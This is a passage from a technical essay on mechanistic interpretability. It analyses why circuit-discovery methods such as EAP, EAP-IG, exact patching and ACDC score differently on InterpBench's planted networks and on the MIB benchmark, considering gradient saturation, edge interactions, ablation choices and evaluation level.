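and the loss falls with D at a rate of 1/(1 + e^D). When the network is confident, D is large and the slope is almost 0. Suppose patching one edge moves D steadily from 10 to −10, so that the loss rises from nearly 0 to about 10. The methods would estimate this rise as follows:

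| Method and metric | Slope used | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, cross-entropy | 0.000045 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| EAP-IG with five steps, cross-entropy | 0.4 | 8 | 10 |
| EAP, logit difference | 1 | 20 | 20 |

EAP-IG does well because four of its five points are closer to the counterfactual, where the network gives the original answer a lower probability or ranks the other answer above it.

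Within a single example, this error shrinks all edge scores by the same factor. But EAP averages over many examples, and the slope at D = 2 is about 2,600 times the slope at D = 10. EAP's ranking would then depend almost entirely on the inputs where the network is least certain, and the network may not use every part of the circuit on those inputs.

This could also explain why EAP does fairly well on MIB's planted model, where Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference as the metric. The logit difference does not flatten even when the network is very confident, although the gradient may still vanish inside the network, for instance where an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position. The cross-entropy explanation is only an inference from the two set-ups. Running EAP with the logit difference on the InterpBench models would test it.

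The CMD scores give some independent evidence that the planted networks are hard for EAP. On the 16 networks Tan and colleagues used, EAP's average CMD is about three times that of EAP-IG, whereas the two are nearly equal on MIB's language models. But EAP's median AUROC on the planted networks is high, so EAP does badly on only some of them.

The small-gradient explanation is weaker for subnetwork probing. If small gradients had prevented edge SP from learning a good mask, its circuits should have failed to preserve behaviour, but it has the second-best CMD of the eight methods. Its lower AUROC more likely comes from its objective, which does not reward keeping a planted edge that isn't needed to preserve behaviour.

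### Edges that depend on each other

Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may fall short partly because it tests edges one at a time, and those results may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together, for example when either of two edges is sufficient.

This weakness is real, but it doesn't explain the scores. Exact patching should struggle on GPT-2 Small, which has backup heads, yet it has the best CMD there. It should do well on planted networks, which are supposed to have only one route to the answer. In InterpBench's own IOI model, single-node swaps separate the planted circuit cleanly from the rest of the model. MIB's planted model has the same dimensions and a similar training procedure, so a method that measures effects exactly should find its circuit. The score of 0.28 therefore looks more like a problem with the set-up, such as the sign of the scores or the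 answer key, than a failure of exact patching.

Uniform gradient sampling ablates many edges at once, so methods like it should do best if interactions are the main reason for the conflict. Mueller and colleagues note that it isn't the top performer. It ranks fourth on the planted model and ties for second on GPT-2 Small, though its rank is more consistent than that of most methods.

Interactions probably influence CMD more in language models. Exact patching measures an edge's effect while the rest of the model is intact, but CMD tests a small circuit with nearly everything else ablated. An edge can behave quite differently in the two settings. Tan and colleagues mention copy suppression, in which an attention head pushes down an answer that earlier components have promoted. If a circuit leaves out those components, the head has nothing to suppress, so the effect measured in the intact model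 no longer applies. But EAP and EAP-IG also score edges separately, so this cannot explain why one beats the other.

### Replacement values and the level of evaluation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* drew attention in 2024 to how much a circuit's score depends on the way researchers ablate the rest of the model. MIB's results show that the choice of replacement value can affect the two kinds of test in opposite ways. With mean values instead of counterfactual ones, EAP does slightly better on the planted model and much worse on GPT-2 Small.

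The counterfactual that Mueller and colleagues use for IOI may be partly responsible. It changes only the repeated name, so in the sentence about Mary and John it would replace the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Bob". Every activation before that word is the same in both sentences, because this kind of transformer computes each activation from only the current and earlier words. A counterfactual swap therefore cannot detect an edge that matters only at those earlier positions, and a circuit can omit such an edge without losing faithfulness. The answer key may still list it, and mean ablation may detect it. But a gap of 0.05 in AUROC on one network could easily be chance, so the large difference on GPT-2 Small is more reliable.

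Researchers can also evaluate the same circuit at two levels. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if the method selected any of them. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit with one edge from each of ten first-layer heads has ten edges at the edge level and 4,090 at the source level, about an eighth of the graph.

Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters for the 75 ACDC circuits from their copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to predict D. In four conditions, they drew tokens from different frequency bands in the training text, and in a control condition they sampled tokens by frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of the five models. Source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points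 over edge-level evaluation, which is enough to make a circuit that hardly works seem to explain the task.

Even repeated runs within one band gave different edges, and edge-level evaluation showed that circuits from different bands were largely interchangeable. This negative result could mean the tests are too weak to detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed very small effects, because the smallest accuracy advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

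InterpBench and MIB both score edges, so the level of evaluation does not directly explain why they disagree, but it helps explain the results for methods that select nodes. On the networks that Tan and colleagues used, node SP has the lowest AUROC of all eight methods but a better CMD than EAP. The extra edges it keeps hurt its score mainly on AUROC.

If ACDC returns different but equally good circuits on each run, a test that compares edges will give each run a different score, while CMD will hardly change. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that most runs select. This should make comparisons with a known circuit more stable, although it could also discard an edge that an equivalent one replaces in some runs.

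### Does failure on small circuits predict failure on large ones?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small, that each has only one circuit, and that results on them may not carry over to larger models. They still argue that InterpBench is useful as a "worst-case analysis". If a method can't find accurate circuits in these networks, they say, it won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

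The argument treats the planted networks as an easy test, so it works only if they are at least as easy as language models in every respect that matters to the method. They clearly meet that condition on size, since the median graph that Tan and colleagues tested has 262 edges, compared with more than 32,000 in GPT-2 Small. But if training has flattened the gradients, the planted networks are harder for EAP than an ordinary model would be, and EAP's failure on them is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

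MIB seems to offer two counterexamples, but neither is conclusive. Exact patching fails on the planted model and does very well on GPT-2 Small, though the failure is probably due more to the set-up than to the method. EAP fails on the 16 main InterpBench models and does well on language models when measured by CMD. But it does much better on MIB's planted model and on most of the networks in the later test, so it does not fail on planted circuits in general.

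A good CMD doesn't mean a method has found the right circuit in a language model, so a defender of the argument can also reject both counterexamples on that ground. But then no result on a language model could count against the argument, since nobody knows the right circuits there. The testable version of the claim is that methods which fail on planted circuits will also fail to preserve behaviour in language models, and the evidence for this is mixed. Node attribution patching does badly both on planted circuits and at preserving behaviour, which fits the claim.

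One reply to the objection that training artefacts cause the failures is that EAP-IG and edge SP also use gradients and do reasonably well on the planted networks, so these networks do not make gradient-based methods fail in general. Gupta and colleagues also found that SIIT networks resemble ordinarily trained ones, but their check is less help here because it compared weight histograms and the behaviour of ACDC, neither of which involves gradients. A better check would run EAP and exact patching on SIIT networks and on ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. If EAP's estimates were equally poor in both, the fault would be in EAP, whereas if they were poor only in the SIIT networks, it would be in the training. Repeating the comparison with SIIT stopped earlier would show whether pushing the networks to 100% causes the problem.

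The other objection is that success may not transfer. Information flow routes is a good example. On MIB's planted model it has the same AUROC as EAP-IG-inputs, 0.71, but on IOI in the language models it does far worse:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
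| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

In the two largest models, its CMD is worse than random. The method gives high scores to large contributions, even constant ones. In a network that does only one task, a large contribution is probably relevant to that task. A language model does many things at once, so a large contribution may be unrelated to the names in the sentence.

This objection matters to anyone who uses an InterpBench ranking to choose a method for a language model. It does not affect the worst-case argument, whose only conclusion is that failure is informative. ACDC ranks at or near the top on planted circuits, but MIB has no scores for it. EAP-IG has stronger support because it does well on both kinds of test, although the version that did best varied.

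Planting several circuits in one network would address part of the problem. A component could then write a large vector for one task while the benchmark scores another, which would expose the weakness of information flow routes. Planting backup routes and components that push the output away from the right answer would test the other properties that current planted networks lack. The answer key would have to list which edges can replace each other, since a method that finds either route has found a working circuit.
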